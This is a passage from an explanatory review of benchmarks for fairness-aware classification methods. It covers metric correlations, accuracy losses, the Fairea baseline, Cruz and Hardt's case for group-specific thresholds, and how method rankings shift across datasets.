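In another experiment, they varied the number of people in the training set. Most methods gave stable results with at least 1,000 people, and a few did about as well with 100. A dataset the size of German credit may therefore be nearly large enough to train these methods but much too small to compare them.

Friedler and colleagues ended with three recommendations:

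- Report results for more than one plausible way of preparing the data, and compare methods only on data prepared in the same way.
- Introduce a new fairness metric only if it behaves differently from the existing ones.
- Report performance over a moderate number of random splits, because a single split is not enough.

The later teams all repeated their experiments, though ten or even 50 reshuffles of one small file are still weak evidence about new people.

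### Which fairness metrics agree

The recommendation about new metrics came from a finding that many existing ones were correlated. For two combinations of dataset and method, Friedler and her co-authors calculated how strongly the metrics correlated across splits and settings. The metrics fell into two main clusters. One contained metrics that ignore the label, such as the disparate impact ratio and the demographic parity difference. The other contained metrics that compare error rates between groups, and these also correlated with overall accuracy. The authors concluded that a benchmark could use just the error rates for each group and one metric that ignores the label.

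Some of that correlation comes from shared sampling error. The two metrics are calculated from the same 334 people, so an unusual test split moves both.

Chen and colleagues checked the pattern on a much larger scale, with 56 combinations of task and base model. They correlated the changes that the fairness interventions caused in four metrics. The average odds difference, which is the mean of the absolute gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate, correlated at 0.91 with the equal opportunity difference and 0.87 with the demographic parity difference. The first correlation is expected because the equal opportunity difference is one of the two gaps averaged in the average odds difference. The demographic parity and equal opportunity differences correlated at only 0.69, and their positive correlation was significant in only 34 of the 56 combinations.

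Their fourth metric, the gap in the overall error rate, correlated negatively with the other three. Methods that equalized approvals tended to widen the gap in error rates. This contradicts any simple reading of the earlier result, since a benchmark without this metric would not show a side effect of the methods it ranks highly.

Jones and colleagues found that the equal opportunity difference was easier to satisfy than the disparate impact ratio. They rescaled both so that 1 meant no gap. Ordinary classifiers often scored about 0.9 on equal opportunity but mostly stayed below 0.8, the four-fifths rule's threshold, on the disparate impact ratio. Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing a difference with a ratio. The hypothetical lender's original model would score 0.90 on equal opportunity and 0.74 on disparate impact. Nobody has established that 0.8 means the same thing on both scales,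 and Jones and colleagues point out that no guideline sets a fair enough score for equal opportunity.

Islam and colleagues found that a method's results on metrics it was not designed for were mostly unpredictable. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Causality-Aided Trade-off Analysis for Machine Learning Fairness*, tested 12 methods on the same three datasets and likewise found that the choice of fairness metric can change which trade-offs appear. Friedler's group of error-rate metrics is a reasonable way to shorten the list of metrics, but the choice of metric can still affect the results.

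### How much accuracy the methods lost

Jones and his co-authors directly estimated how much requiring fairness reduces accuracy. On each dataset, they compared the most accurate ordinary classifier with the most accurate one whose disparate impact ratio was above 0.8. The second was usually two to four percentage points less accurate. They made the comparison with a fixed cutoff of 0.5, and again with a cutoff that gave about 20% of people a positive decision.

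The exception was a dataset of passengers on the *Titanic*, where accuracy fell by 13 to 16 points. Women's survival rate was 51 points higher than men's, so a model that predicts survival at similar rates for both has to be wrong about many people. Islam and colleagues likewise concluded from their own results that accuracy usually falls more when an ordinary classifier does badly on the metric that a method targets.

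The small losses in the other datasets are less certain than they look. In their tables of the best models, Jones and colleagues reported the single repetition with the highest accuracy. German credit had five repetitions with 500 people in each test split, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about two percentage points. They selected the ordinary classifiers in the same way, which cancels some of the selection bias, but a two-point loss on that dataset could still be due to chance.

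They also found that some fairness-aware classifiers predict probabilities poorly, a problem that accuracy does not measure. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25. The best ordinary classifiers scored below 0.22, while on Adult and *Titanic* the worst fairness-aware ones scored above 0.41. Those probabilities would be useless to a bank for setting interest rates.

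Islam and her co-authors published average results for every method. The table below gives some of their results on the Adult dataset for methods that aim at demographic parity. The ratio is the smaller rate divided by the larger, so it cannot exceed 1.

| Method | Stage | Accuracy | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | no intervention | 84% | 0.27 |
| Weighted resampling | preprocessing | 77% | 0.79 |
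| Feldman's feature adjustment | preprocessing | 79% | 0.80 |
| Zafar's covariance limit, with a cap on lost accuracy | in-processing | 82% | 0.74 |
| Training with a statistical bound on the gap | in-processing | 72% | 0.98 |
| Reject option classification | postprocessing | 76% | 0.95 |

(Reject option classification changes the predictions the model is least sure about, in favour of the disadvantaged group.)

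A model that predicted a low income for everyone in the Adult dataset would be right about 75% of the time, with no fairness gap. The method with the smallest gap in the table is less accurate than that. On COMPAS, one in-processing method had almost perfect scores on all the group metrics and an accuracy of 54%, because it predicted no rearrest for nearly every defendant.

The same study is a common source for the claim that postprocessing is inferior. Islam and colleagues report that it was on average 2–5% less accurate than preprocessing and in-processing methods with the same target. In their cross-validated averages, the difference varies by dataset. For methods aimed at demographic parity, it works out at about one percentage point on Adult, two on COMPAS and seven on German credit, which has only 300 people in its test split. Only one postprocessing method had that target. Postprocessing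 did better when the researchers introduced errors into the COMPAS training records of half the Black defendants and a tenth of the others. Most of the other methods lost 5–10% of their accuracy, but errors in the features hardly affected postprocessing, which does not use them.

### The Fairea baseline

A model can close the gap by giving everyone the same answer, so a fairness-aware method should do better than giving that answer to some people at random. Hort, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this idea as a baseline in *Fairea*. They replace a random 10% of an ordinary model's predictions with the majority label, then 20%, and so on up to 100%. Each step is a deliberately crude way to reduce the gap, and the resulting models form a line on the chart of accuracy against unfairness.

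For the hypothetical lender, the majority label is "approve". If the lender replaces a randomly chosen half of its decisions with approvals, the approval rate rises from 65% to 82.5% for men and from 48% to 74% for women. The demographic parity difference falls from 0.17 to 0.085, and the expected accuracy is 71.7%, halfway between the original 76.7% and the 66.7% it would get by approving everyone.

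The lender's version with separate cutoffs has an accuracy of 75.7% and a demographic parity difference of 0.04. At that gap the random baseline has an accuracy of about 69%, nearly seven points worse. Fairea places every result in one of five regions:

| Region | Accuracy compared with the original model | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| Win-win | higher | smaller |
| Good trade-off | lower, but above the baseline | smaller |
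| Poor trade-off | lower, and below the baseline | smaller |
| Inverted trade-off | higher | larger |
| Lose-lose | lower | larger |

Hort and colleagues applied this to 12 methods. In 15% of cases the method had a worse trade-off than the random baseline, and in another 34% it reduced accuracy and increased the gap. So in nearly half the cases, random replacement or doing nothing would have been better.

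The baseline works only with metrics under which identical treatment is perfectly fair, and the gap in error rates is not such a metric. The lender's original model is wrong for 23% of men and 24% of women. Approving everyone would be wrong for 30% of men and 40% of women, the shares who default. Random replacement would therefore increase the gap from one percentage point to ten. Chen and colleagues encountered this problem and left the error rate gap out of their trade-off analysis.

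More awkwardly, the steepness of the baseline depends on the dataset. Chen and her co-authors included data from a Portuguese bank in which 87.3% of clients turned down a deposit account. If an ordinary model is right 90% of the time on this data, the accuracy baseline falls only from 90% to 87.3%, and a method that loses three points counts as a poor trade-off however much fairer it is. On COMPAS, where the majority label covers 54.5% of people, the baseline for a model with 68% accuracy falls by over 13 points. They found worse trade-offs on unbalanced datasets and attributed this to the difficulty of the task, but at least for accuracy, some of the effect comes from the baseline itself.

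### What Chen and colleagues measured

Chen and colleagues ran each of 938 combinations of method, task and base model on 50 random splits, with 70% of the data for training. They compared each combination's 50 results with those of the ordinary model using a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the results together and checks whether one set tends to rank higher.

Accuracy fell significantly in 66% of the combinations. Across all 11 of their performance metrics the average was 53%. Fairness improved significantly in 46%, averaged over four metrics:

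| Fairness metric | Combinations with a significant improvement |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity difference | 59% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 52% |
| Average odds difference | 50% |
| Gap in error rates | 24% |

These figures are low for methods meant to reduce gaps, but they are not failure rates. A method designed for demographic parity lowers them whenever it does not reduce the gap in error rates. The gaps were also unsigned, so chance keeps their average above zero. In German credit, with 300 people held out and a true positive rate of 85%, a method with no true gap between younger and older borrowers would still show an average gap of about five points. A method that removed a modest gap could therefore easily appear to have had no effect.

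Their other main result is that 25% of runs fell in the lose-lose region. But they compared each run with the ordinary model's average, so a method with no effect would have about a quarter of its runs there anyway if chance moved accuracy and the gap independently. The differences between methods are more informative. Reweighing had 12% of its runs in the lose-lose region, while one version of a postprocessing method that tries to equalize error rates and keep scores calibrated had 68%, which chance cannot explain.

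Learning fair representations, the preprocessing method that hides group membership, improved fairness in 71% of cases, more than any other method. It also reduced performance in nearly all of them, usually by a lot. Reweighing harmed performance the least, reducing it significantly in 27% of cases.

### Who wins depends on the score

Chen and her co-authors found that the best method depended on the measure. Reweighing landed in the win-win or good regions most often, 77% of the time. But when they measured how far each method was above the baseline, Fairway had the best result in 30% of scenarios and reweighing in 13%. Fairway removes training records with ambiguous labels, then searches for settings that do well on both accuracy and fairness. Reweighing seems to be a safe choice that seldom has the largest benefit.

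The best method also changed with the dataset. A preprocessing method that makes small random changes to the training data was best in 77% of scenarios for sex on COMPAS, and in none for Adult or German credit. Reweighing was best in 28% of scenarios for age on German credit, but never for sex on the same dataset.

Some disagreements between the studies come from the choice of performance metric. Islam and her co-authors found that reject option classification classified only 67% of people in the German credit dataset correctly, less than the 70% from approving everyone. In the study by Chen and colleagues, two of the three versions of the same method were among the five best overall. All three ranked 10th or 11th of 17 on accuracy, but between second and sixth on macro-average recall, the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Most of the trade-off scores used metrics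 that, like macro-average recall, weight both labels equally, so low accuracy hurt the method's overall ranking less.

Jones and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a cutoff or a fairness setting at all. They proposed a score called fair efficiency:

Θ = 2 × K_p × K_f ÷ (K_p + K_f)

K_p is predictive performance averaged over the method's fairness settings. K_f is a fairness metric averaged over those settings and over every cutoff from 0 to 1. If K_p is 0.6 and K_f is 0.8, for example, the combined score Θ is 0.69. The ordinary classifiers were competitive with the fairness-aware ones on this score.

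The averaging explains much of that. K_f includes cutoffs near zero, where a model approves nearly everyone and the groups are bound to look equal. Reweighing is either on or off, so half of its score comes from an ordinary model with reweighing off. The constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues scored badly because its fairness peaked over a narrow range of settings, although a developer would pick a setting in that range.

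When Jones and his co-authors instead looked for the most accurate model with a disparate impact ratio above 0.8, two versions of Zafar's method won nine of 16 comparisons. The method had looked promising but unstable in the 2018 experiments. Jones and his co-authors reported only three to five repetitions of each comparison, and only the best repetition for these winners, so readers can't tell from the tables whether the method was still unstable.

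### Where the studies agree and disagree

| | Friedler and colleagues | Jones and colleagues | Islam and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One method best everywhere? | no | no | no | no; the top method led in 30% of scenarios |
| Loss of accuracy | visible trade-off, no overall figure | usually 2–4 points to reach a ratio of 0.8 | larger where the original gap is larger | significant in 66% of combinations |
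| Do fairness metrics agree? | most fall into two groups | equal opportunity is easier to satisfy | unpredictable outside a method's target | three move together, the error rate gap does not |
| Best stage | no verdict; postprocessing not tested | no clear pattern; postprocessing not tested | preprocessing and in-processing | depends on the task |
| Stable across splits? | no | no verdict | yes | no verdict |
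| Smallest test split | about 40 (Ricci) | 500 (German credit) | 300 (German credit) | 300 (German credit) |
| Uncertainty reported | single splits plotted; standard deviations for Adult | spread of fair efficiency; best repetition only for the top models | averages without error ranges; separate plot of the spread on Adult | significance tests and effect sizes over 50 splits |

The agreement in the top row is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. All four teams used Adult and German credit, and three used COMPAS, so they were partly testing on the same people. Small test splits would also make the ranking of the methods vary by chance from dataset to dataset, even if one method were slightly better on all of them.

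All four teams also compared men with women on the German credit data, which cannot be used to tell the two apart. Grömping's correction came out too late for the first study but before the other three. Chen and her co-authors also tested age, and their age results are the only ones from the four studies on this dataset that compare groups the data can identify.

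## Do complex methods beat adjusting decision thresholds?

Islam and colleagues found postprocessing less accurate than the other kinds of intervention, and many researchers had assumed the same. Cruz and Hardt reached the opposite conclusion in a 2023 preprint that became a conference paper in 2024. In every experiment, taking the single most accurate model and giving each group its own decision threshold matched or beat all the preprocessing and in-processing methods they tested, however large a gap between groups they allowed.

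If that is right, much of the research since 2016 has been an attempt to improve on a method already close to the best possible. Hardt helped invent that method, so the details of the test matter.

### The experiment

Cruz and Hardt combined five fairness methods with four base models: logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest (which averages many decision trees) and gradient-boosted trees. Of the two preprocessing methods, one learns fair representations and the other removes the correlation between the features and the sensitive attribute. The three in-processing methods were two versions of the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues, and FairGBM, which builds fairness constraints into gradient boosting. Some methods work only with certain base models, which left 16 combinations. The comparison also included the four base models on their own, for a total of 20.

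They used six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million rows, leaving out COMPAS and German credit because of the defects in those files. Five came from folktables, the package of census data, and they used each of these twice, once with the four largest racial groups and once with only white and Black people. The sixth was the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS), where the task is to predict who will use a lot of medical care. In each of the resulting 11 scenarios, they trained every combination 50 times with randomly chosen settings, which produced 1,000 models per scenario and 11,000 in total.

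The study used 60% of the census data for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. It used the validation data to choose one model and set its decision thresholds, then plotted that model's test results against those of all 1,000 models. The comparison therefore included any models that scored well on the test data by chance, which makes it, if anything, slightly unfair to postprocessing.

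### Unprocessing, with the lender's numbers

According to the paper, postprocessing has a poor reputation because of two errors in earlier comparisons. Researchers compared methods built on different base models, so a better learning algorithm could be mistaken for a better fairness method. They also compared methods at different levels of fairness, because postprocessing software usually forces error rates to be exactly equal across groups, while most other methods leave some gap.

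The hypothetical lender can make both mistakes. Its original model classified 230 of 300 people correctly, or 227 with separate cutoffs. Suppose a rival model trained with constraints classifies 223 correctly. It approves 112 of the 140 men who repaid and 21 of the 60 men who defaulted, and 45 of the 60 women who repaid and 13 of the 40 women who defaulted.

The rival is less accurate than the original model but has a smaller gap, so neither dominates the other. Unprocessing makes them comparable by removing the rival's fairness constraint after training. The lender keeps the rival's scores and moves each group's cutoff to wherever the most decisions are right, ignoring the gap:

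1. Lowering the men's cutoff admits four more men who repaid and two more who defaulted, a net gain of two correct decisions.
2. Raising the women's cutoff turns away five women who defaulted and two who repaid, a net gain of three.
3. The unprocessed rival is now right about 228 people, against 230 for the original model, whose cutoffs were already the most accurate ones.
4. The original model has the better scores, so the lender sets separate cutoffs on those and allows the same gap as the rival had.

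| Model | Correct, of 300 | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 230 | 0.15 |
| Rival, unprocessed | 228 | 0.18 |
| Original with separate cutoffs | 227 | 0.05 |
| Rival as trained | 223 | 0.05 |

At a gap of 0.05, the original model with separate cutoffs makes four more correct decisions than the constrained model, which makes 223. If forcing the gap to exactly zero reduced the original model's total to 222, a researcher who compared that figure with 223 would conclude that constrained training was better, even though only the constrained model had been allowed a gap of 0.05.

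Cruz and Hardt unprocessed all 1,000 models on each dataset to find the most accurate one. They then set that model's decision thresholds for each permitted gap, varying the gap in steps of 0.01.

### Allowing a small gap

To put postprocessing on the same terms as its rivals, they needed a version that could leave a gap of a chosen size. Their relaxed equalized odds constraint requires, for every pair of groups a and b and for both labels y,

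|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b, Y = y)| ≤ r

The error rates must be equal when r = 0. Setting r = 1 removes this constraint, so the calculation amounts to unprocessing.

Each possible cutoff gives a group a false positive rate and a true positive rate, which can be plotted as a point on a chart. Choosing at random between two cutoffs can reach any point on the straight line between their points. When r = 0, all the groups must share a single point, which the model must be able to reach even for the group it predicts worst. The other groups then get worse predictions than the model could give them, often because it decides some of their cases at random. When r = 0.05, the groups' false positive rates can differ by up to 0.05, and so can their true positive rates. In the paper's illustration, that was enough to make random decisions unnecessary.

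The best set of points is the one that minimizes the overall error rate,

P(Y = 0) × FPR + P(Y = 1) × (1 − TPR)

Adjusting decision thresholds means solving a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem, which usually takes a few seconds. Agarwal and colleagues' constrained training took at least ten times as long as training the base model alone.

### What they found

On all six datasets, the postprocessed model dominated the other models or matched them within 95% confidence intervals. Learning fair representations could reduce the gap a great deal, but with a large loss of accuracy. Constrained training and FairGBM were the strongest of the other methods.

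Unprocessing also suggested why the methods performed so similarly. Without their fairness constraint, the fairness-aware models moved into the same range of accuracy and unfairness as the ordinary ones on the income task. The two kinds of model produced largely interchangeable scores, and most of the difference between the finished classifiers came from their decision thresholds.

The results do not quite match the paper's advice to take the best unconstrained model and adjust its cutoffs. Gradient boosting produced the most accurate scores on all five census tasks, but on three of them the winning version had been trained with a fairness method and then unprocessed. Cruz and Hardt reply that such a method must have won by finding more accurate scores, perhaps because it used more computing time. That seems fair, but a developer who followed their procedure exactly would have had to train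 the fairness-aware models too.

Some of the 11 scenarios are also more informative than others. With only white and Black people in the data, the most accurate models for predicting employment and changes of address had gaps below 0.01 before anyone adjusted them, so almost any method would look good on those tasks. The income task is a harder test, since its most accurate model had a gap of 0.38 across four racial groups and 0.16 across two.

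### Why accurate scores should be enough

A score is Bayes optimal if it equals a person's true chance of having a positive label, given everything the data contain about them. Hardt and colleagues proved in 2016 that with such a score, no classifier satisfying equalized odds can beat the best one that uses only the score and the person's group.

The proof replaces any classifier that uses all of an applicant's features with a rule that needs only the applicant's score and group. The rule randomly draws a person from the same group with the same score and gives the applicant the decision the original classifier would give that person. People with the same score are equally likely to repay, whatever their other features, so the simpler rule has the same accuracy and the same error rates for every group, on average, as the original classifier.

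The theorem also has a version for real scores, which only approximate the ideal score. Let d be the largest difference, over all groups, labels and cutoffs, between the shares of people that the real and ideal scores put above the cutoff. Postprocessing the real score then adds at most 2√2 × d to the best possible loss. If d is 0.01, the extra error can be up to 2.8 percentage points, which is as large as many of the differences between methods in earlier benchmarks. The theorem therefore makes the experimental result unsurprising but doesn't guarantee it.

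According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), group-specific cutoffs are also the best rule under demographic parity, or when only true positive rates or only false positive rates must match across groups. Cruz and Hardt, however, tested only equalized odds.

### When postprocessing fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) constructs cases in which postprocessing does no better than a coin toss. Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership, coded 0 or 1, matches the outcome 90% of the time, and a single other feature matches it 80% of the time, independently of group once the outcome is known. A model trained only to minimize errors will predict from group membership and ignore the feature. Its output then depends only on group, so postprocessing can equalize the error rates only by treating everyone alike, which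 is right half the time. Predicting from the feature would have been right 80% of the time, with equal error rates in both groups.

The trouble comes from training a model to output a yes or no. A model that estimated probabilities would use both pieces of information and produce four scores:

| | Feature is 0 | Feature is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Group 1 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

A cutoff of 0.2 for group 0 and 0.8 for group 1 would then approve exactly the people whose feature is 1. Postprocessing recovers the best fair classifier, as the theorem implies.

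Woodworth and colleagues' other example shows that probabilities are not always enough. A model restricted to one feature will again use group membership, and no choice of cutoffs can restore information the model never used. They concluded that fairness has to be part of training, followed by a correction.

Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. Gradient boosting outputs probabilities and can use every feature, so its scores are probably close to optimal on large tables of census data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and they suggest that scores may be further from optimal on smaller datasets.

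### Later tests

None of the later studies described here repeats the full experiment with unprocessing, but several test parts of the claim. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) included Cruz and Hardt's software among ten methods and used it for demographic parity when predicting public health insurance. The strictest limit on several attributes at once required each group's rate of positive predictions to be within 10% of the overall rate. Only two methods met it, postprocessing with 77.5% accuracy and constrained training with 49.6%. A model with no intervention had 78.8% accuracy.

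The same software did badly when its output was judged as a score. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with a positive label scores higher than one with a negative label, fell from 81.2% for the unmodified model to below 70% after postprocessing. It fell because postprocessing turns scores into yes-or-no decisions, which matters if a loan officer wants to see a score before deciding.

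Defrance and colleagues trained the methods on people's guesses about how each of 856 students would do, then tested them against both the guesses and the actual outcomes. The methods with the better trade-off on the guesses did worse on the outcomes. The dataset is small, but the problem applies to the whole optimality argument, which concerns the best fair predictions of whatever label the data contain. If that label is biased, a method that reproduces it less accurately may be preferable.

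Papers that propose new in-processing methods still sometimes report beating postprocessing. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), a penalty added during training gave 83.3% accuracy on Adult with an equalized odds gap of 2.3 points, while postprocessing gave 80.3% with a gap of 2.1. The three-point difference in accuracy is large, but the table compares finished classifiers without unprocessing them, so it cannot show whether the new method handles fairness better or just started from better scores. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports nearly identical trade-offs for an in-processing method and a postprocessing version of it on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, though German credit is too small to tell most methods apart.

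Work from 2026 tested postprocessing under more varied conditions and mostly supports it. Angelozzi and Arcolezi trained models on artificial records, generated with added noise to protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Postprocessing tended to give the most stable balance of fairness and accuracy as the amount of noise changed, though reweighing was also reliable. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) extends postprocessing to predictive parity, which requires that people who get a positive decision are equally likely to have a positive label in each group. On Californian income data, accuracy fell only from 81.90% to 81.67%, although parity was approximate for new people.

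In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied Fairlearn's postprocessing tool to eight prediction tasks, aiming for demographic parity. Of 14 models that began with a gap above 0.2, the tool reduced the gap for only nine. Four of the five failures were on COMPAS and a census dataset, where the gap was the difference between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of positive predictions, however few people those groups contained. The COMPAS test set had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, postprocessing reduced the gap for every model on both datasets.

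The remaining failure was a random forest predicting students' grades, where the gap rose from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had set the cutoffs on the same records that trained the model. A random forest can fit those records almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to how it will score new students. With cutoffs set on held-out records, the gap fell to 0.007, though a figure that low is probably partly luck because the whole dataset has only 395 students. Cruz and Hardt had avoided this problem by setting their cutoffs on validation data.

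He also found cases where postprocessing increased a gap that was already tiny. On loans to farm businesses, one model's gap rose from 0.009 to 0.031. But the tool was maximizing balanced accuracy, which gives defaults and repayments equal weight, so it raised the predicted default rate from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business. Relative to those higher rates, the new gap is smaller than the original. The high predicted rates would be a bigger problem for a lender, since only 5% of the loans actually defaulted.

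### Deciding without the sensitive attribute

In the four-score example above, the fair rule approves someone in group 0 with a 31% chance of repaying and refuses someone in group 1 with a 69% chance. It equalises the error rates by treating people differently because of their group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* calls the explicit use of a protected attribute in a decision "disparate treatment", which is also a term in American discrimination law. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cutoff scores on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Rules differ between countries and between uses, but a US employer could not adopt Cruz and Hardt's recommendation for such a test.

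Postprocessing can also be impractical. Defrance and colleagues note that getting the sensitive attribute for every prediction is often infeasible. Nine of the 12 postprocessing methods listed in *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) need it when making decisions.

*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) describes LinearPost, a method that replaces the attribute with an estimate, predicted from the other features, of how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. For demographic parity, the applicant's cutoff is the average of the group cutoffs, weighted by those probabilities. If the cutoffs were 0.5 for men and 0.4 for women, an applicant with a 70% chance of being a woman would face a cutoff of 0.43. Equalized odds requires a model that predicts group and label together. A court might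 not accept the use of an estimate of someone's sex any more readily than the use of their actual sex.

Postprocessing loses some of its advantage when it cannot use the sensitive attribute. Xian and Zhao compared methods that do not use the attribute on Adult, COMPAS, census income data and a set of short biographies. In-processing could reach higher accuracy, but in most cases it could not shrink the gaps between groups as much as postprocessing could. When they let their own method use the attribute, it was generally more accurate and usually reached smaller gaps.

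That is consistent with Cruz and Hardt, whose postprocessed model always knew each person's group, but it means their ranking may not apply to an organization that cannot use this information. In theory, in-processing and postprocessing can perform equally well even without it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a method of each kind that works without the attribute in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, and proved that both approach the same best possible trade-off as the data grow.

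### What the large test sets made visible

The census income task has more than 300,000 people in its test split. If a model is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy on that many people has a 95% margin of error of about 0.14 percentage points. With 300 people, the margin is about 4.5 points. Comparing two methods on the same people reduces the error somewhat, but most of the differences that Cruz and Hardt plotted would still be too small to detect on a test split the size of German credit's. A split that small would also be nearly useless for comparing four racial groups at several permitted gaps.

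Large samples also make "matched within the confidence interval" a stricter standard, because the intervals on a small test set are so wide that a clearly worse method could meet it. MEPS had the widest intervals in the study, even with 15,675 people in its test set, so its agreement with the census results supports the claim less strongly.

But the large amount of data improved postprocessing as well as the measurements. Training on hundreds of thousands of records brings the scores closer to Bayes optimal, and a large validation set makes the cutoffs more precise. If 20% of the German credit dataset were set aside for validation, the cutoff that equalizes the true positive rates would depend on about 22 young borrowers.

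## Do rankings hold across datasets and preprocessing choices?

Cruz and Hardt tested their recommendation on five census tasks and one medical survey. Lenders and hospitals have other data, so a ranking of methods is useful to them only if it holds on datasets the researchers did not test. In October 2025, Simson and colleagues ran the broadest check so far with FairGround, their collection of 44 datasets and the software that prepares them all in the same way. The ranking changed a great deal between datasets. Some of that variation is probably noise, since nine of the datasets have 1,000 rows or fewer.

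### Seven methods on 44 datasets

FairGround's seven methods cover all three stages. The two preprocessing methods are learning fair representations and Feldman's feature adjustment. The four in-processing methods are:

- a grid-search version of the constrained training of Agarwal and colleagues
- adversarial debiasing, which trains a second model to guess each person's group from the classifier's output, and trains the classifier to make that guess fail
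- GerryFair, which looks for unfairness across many overlapping subgroups
- a "meta-algorithm" that accepts several definitions of fairness

FairGround is inconsistent about which method it used as its one postprocessing method. The main text cites Hardt and colleagues' group-specific thresholds, but an appendix table lists calibrated equalized odds, which Angelozzi and Arcolezi treat as a separate method. The calibrated method did badly in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so FairGround's results cannot show whether Cruz and Hardt's recommendation carries over.

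For each run, Simson and colleagues subtracted the score of an ordinary logistic regression from the method's score on the same data. If logistic regression has a gap of 0.12 and the method has one of 0.05, the difference is −0.07. Many differences were within 0.01 of zero, meaning the intervention had almost no effect in those runs.

That threshold is stricter on some datasets than on others. A change of 0.01 is well above the sampling error on ACSIncome, but on Ricci, the smallest dataset, with 118 rows, one changed prediction can move the true positive rate for Black and Hispanic firefighters by about 20 percentage points.

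Both fairness gaps ranged from 0 to 1 across the runs. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive and true negative rates, ranged from about 0.2 to 1.0. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, so a score of 0.2 suggests a tiny test split or a run that went badly wrong.

Learning fair representations, the grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but none was consistently ahead. Adversarial debiasing often lost a lot of accuracy. Learning fair representations sometimes produced no usable model, because training did not converge or because the method gave everyone the same label. Researchers running a benchmark have to decide how to count such failures. If they drop them, the method's average covers only the datasets where it produced a usable model.

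### Which features of a dataset matter

To find out why results differed, the team computed a set of characteristics for each dataset. One was how well a random forest could predict the sensitive attribute from the other features, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each method, they then trained another random forest to predict from these characteristics how much the method would change the scores.

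How well the sensitive attribute could be predicted influenced the forests' predictions of the change in the true positive rate gap for all seven methods. The difference between the groups' rates of positive labels mattered for only some methods. For adversarial debiasing, the shares of binary and integer columns mattered more.

The first result makes sense because if job and marital status reveal a borrower's sex, an ordinary model can treat men and women differently without the column for sex, and an intervention has something to correct. But the importance scores do not show whether high predictability helps or hurts a method, and 136 dataset-attribute combinations are few for separating the effects of dozens of characteristics.

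The 44 datasets also come from only about 22 sources, because the collection counts variants separately. It includes four files from the Portuguese bank, four versions of German credit, three of COMPAS and ten from folktables. Nearly 60% of the datasets are from the United States.

### How much of the instability is noise

If two methods are equally fair, one ranks above the other on a given split only by chance. Simson and colleagues used five splits per dataset. Averaging five results reduces random error by a factor of 2.2 at most, and by less when the splits reuse the same few hundred people. On a dataset the size of German credit, equally fair methods can still easily swap ranks.

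Noise is a much weaker explanation for the census datasets, which have up to 3.2 million rows. Comparing rankings across different splits of the same dataset could help separate noise from real differences between datasets. If the rankings agree across splits but differ across datasets, then how well the methods perform relative to each other does depend on the dataset.

The same problem affects one of the arguments for using more datasets. On Adult, COMPAS and German credit, three of the seven methods never had the smallest gap between true positive rates. Across all 44 datasets, every method had the smallest gap at least once. Chance alone could explain this, though it could also mean that each method suits some kind of data. If all seven methods were equally good and the winner on each dataset were random, a given method would have only about a 0.1% chance of never winning.

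### Choosing datasets that disagree

Few researchers can run everything on 44 datasets, so FairGround includes smaller collections. The selection relies on Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two datasets put the results in the same order and −1 if they put them in opposite orders. It works like this:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute, using the changes that the methods caused in two performance metrics and two fairness metrics.
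2. Start with the combination that has the lowest average correlation with all the others, and remove the rest of that dataset's combinations from the pool.
3. Add the combination with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and again remove the rest of its dataset.
4. Stop at five combinations, or when no remaining candidate has an average correlation below zero.

The second stopping rule gives a collection of 22 datasets. Other collections add a condition, such as an open licence or a limit of one dataset per country.

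Choosing datasets whose rankings correlate weakly is sensible, because a second dataset that ranks the methods exactly like the first adds little. But noise also lowers correlations, so the procedure could favour small datasets whose rankings are partly random. The second dataset chosen, on heart disease, has 303 patients. Overall, though, the procedure does not seem to have favoured small datasets much, since five of the 22 chosen have 1,000 rows or fewer, about the same share as in the full collection.

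The 22 also include three versions of German credit, each with age as a sensitive attribute. All three contain the same 1,000 loans, with different column encodings and, in one case, corrected codes. The procedure uses only average correlations, so the three versions may still give similar rankings. If they don't, column encoding or chance is changing the ranking.

### Datasets with little to correct

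Method rankings can also look odd on a dataset where the ordinary model already treats the groups almost equally. In *FFB*, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) checked for this before comparing any methods by training an ordinary neural network ten times on each dataset, with a new split and seed each time. Some of their results for the demographic parity difference are below, with the standard deviation over the ten runs.

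| Dataset and sensitive attribute | Gap, in percentage points | Recommended for fairness tests? |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.8 ± 3.5 | yes |
| Adult, sex | 16.7 ± 0.7 | yes |
| German credit, age | 12.2 ± 6.0 | no |
| ACSIncome, sex | 9.1 ± 0.3 | yes |
| ACSPublicCoverage, sex | 2.1 ± 0.6 | no |
| ACSPublicCoverage, race | 0.5 ± 0.3 | no |
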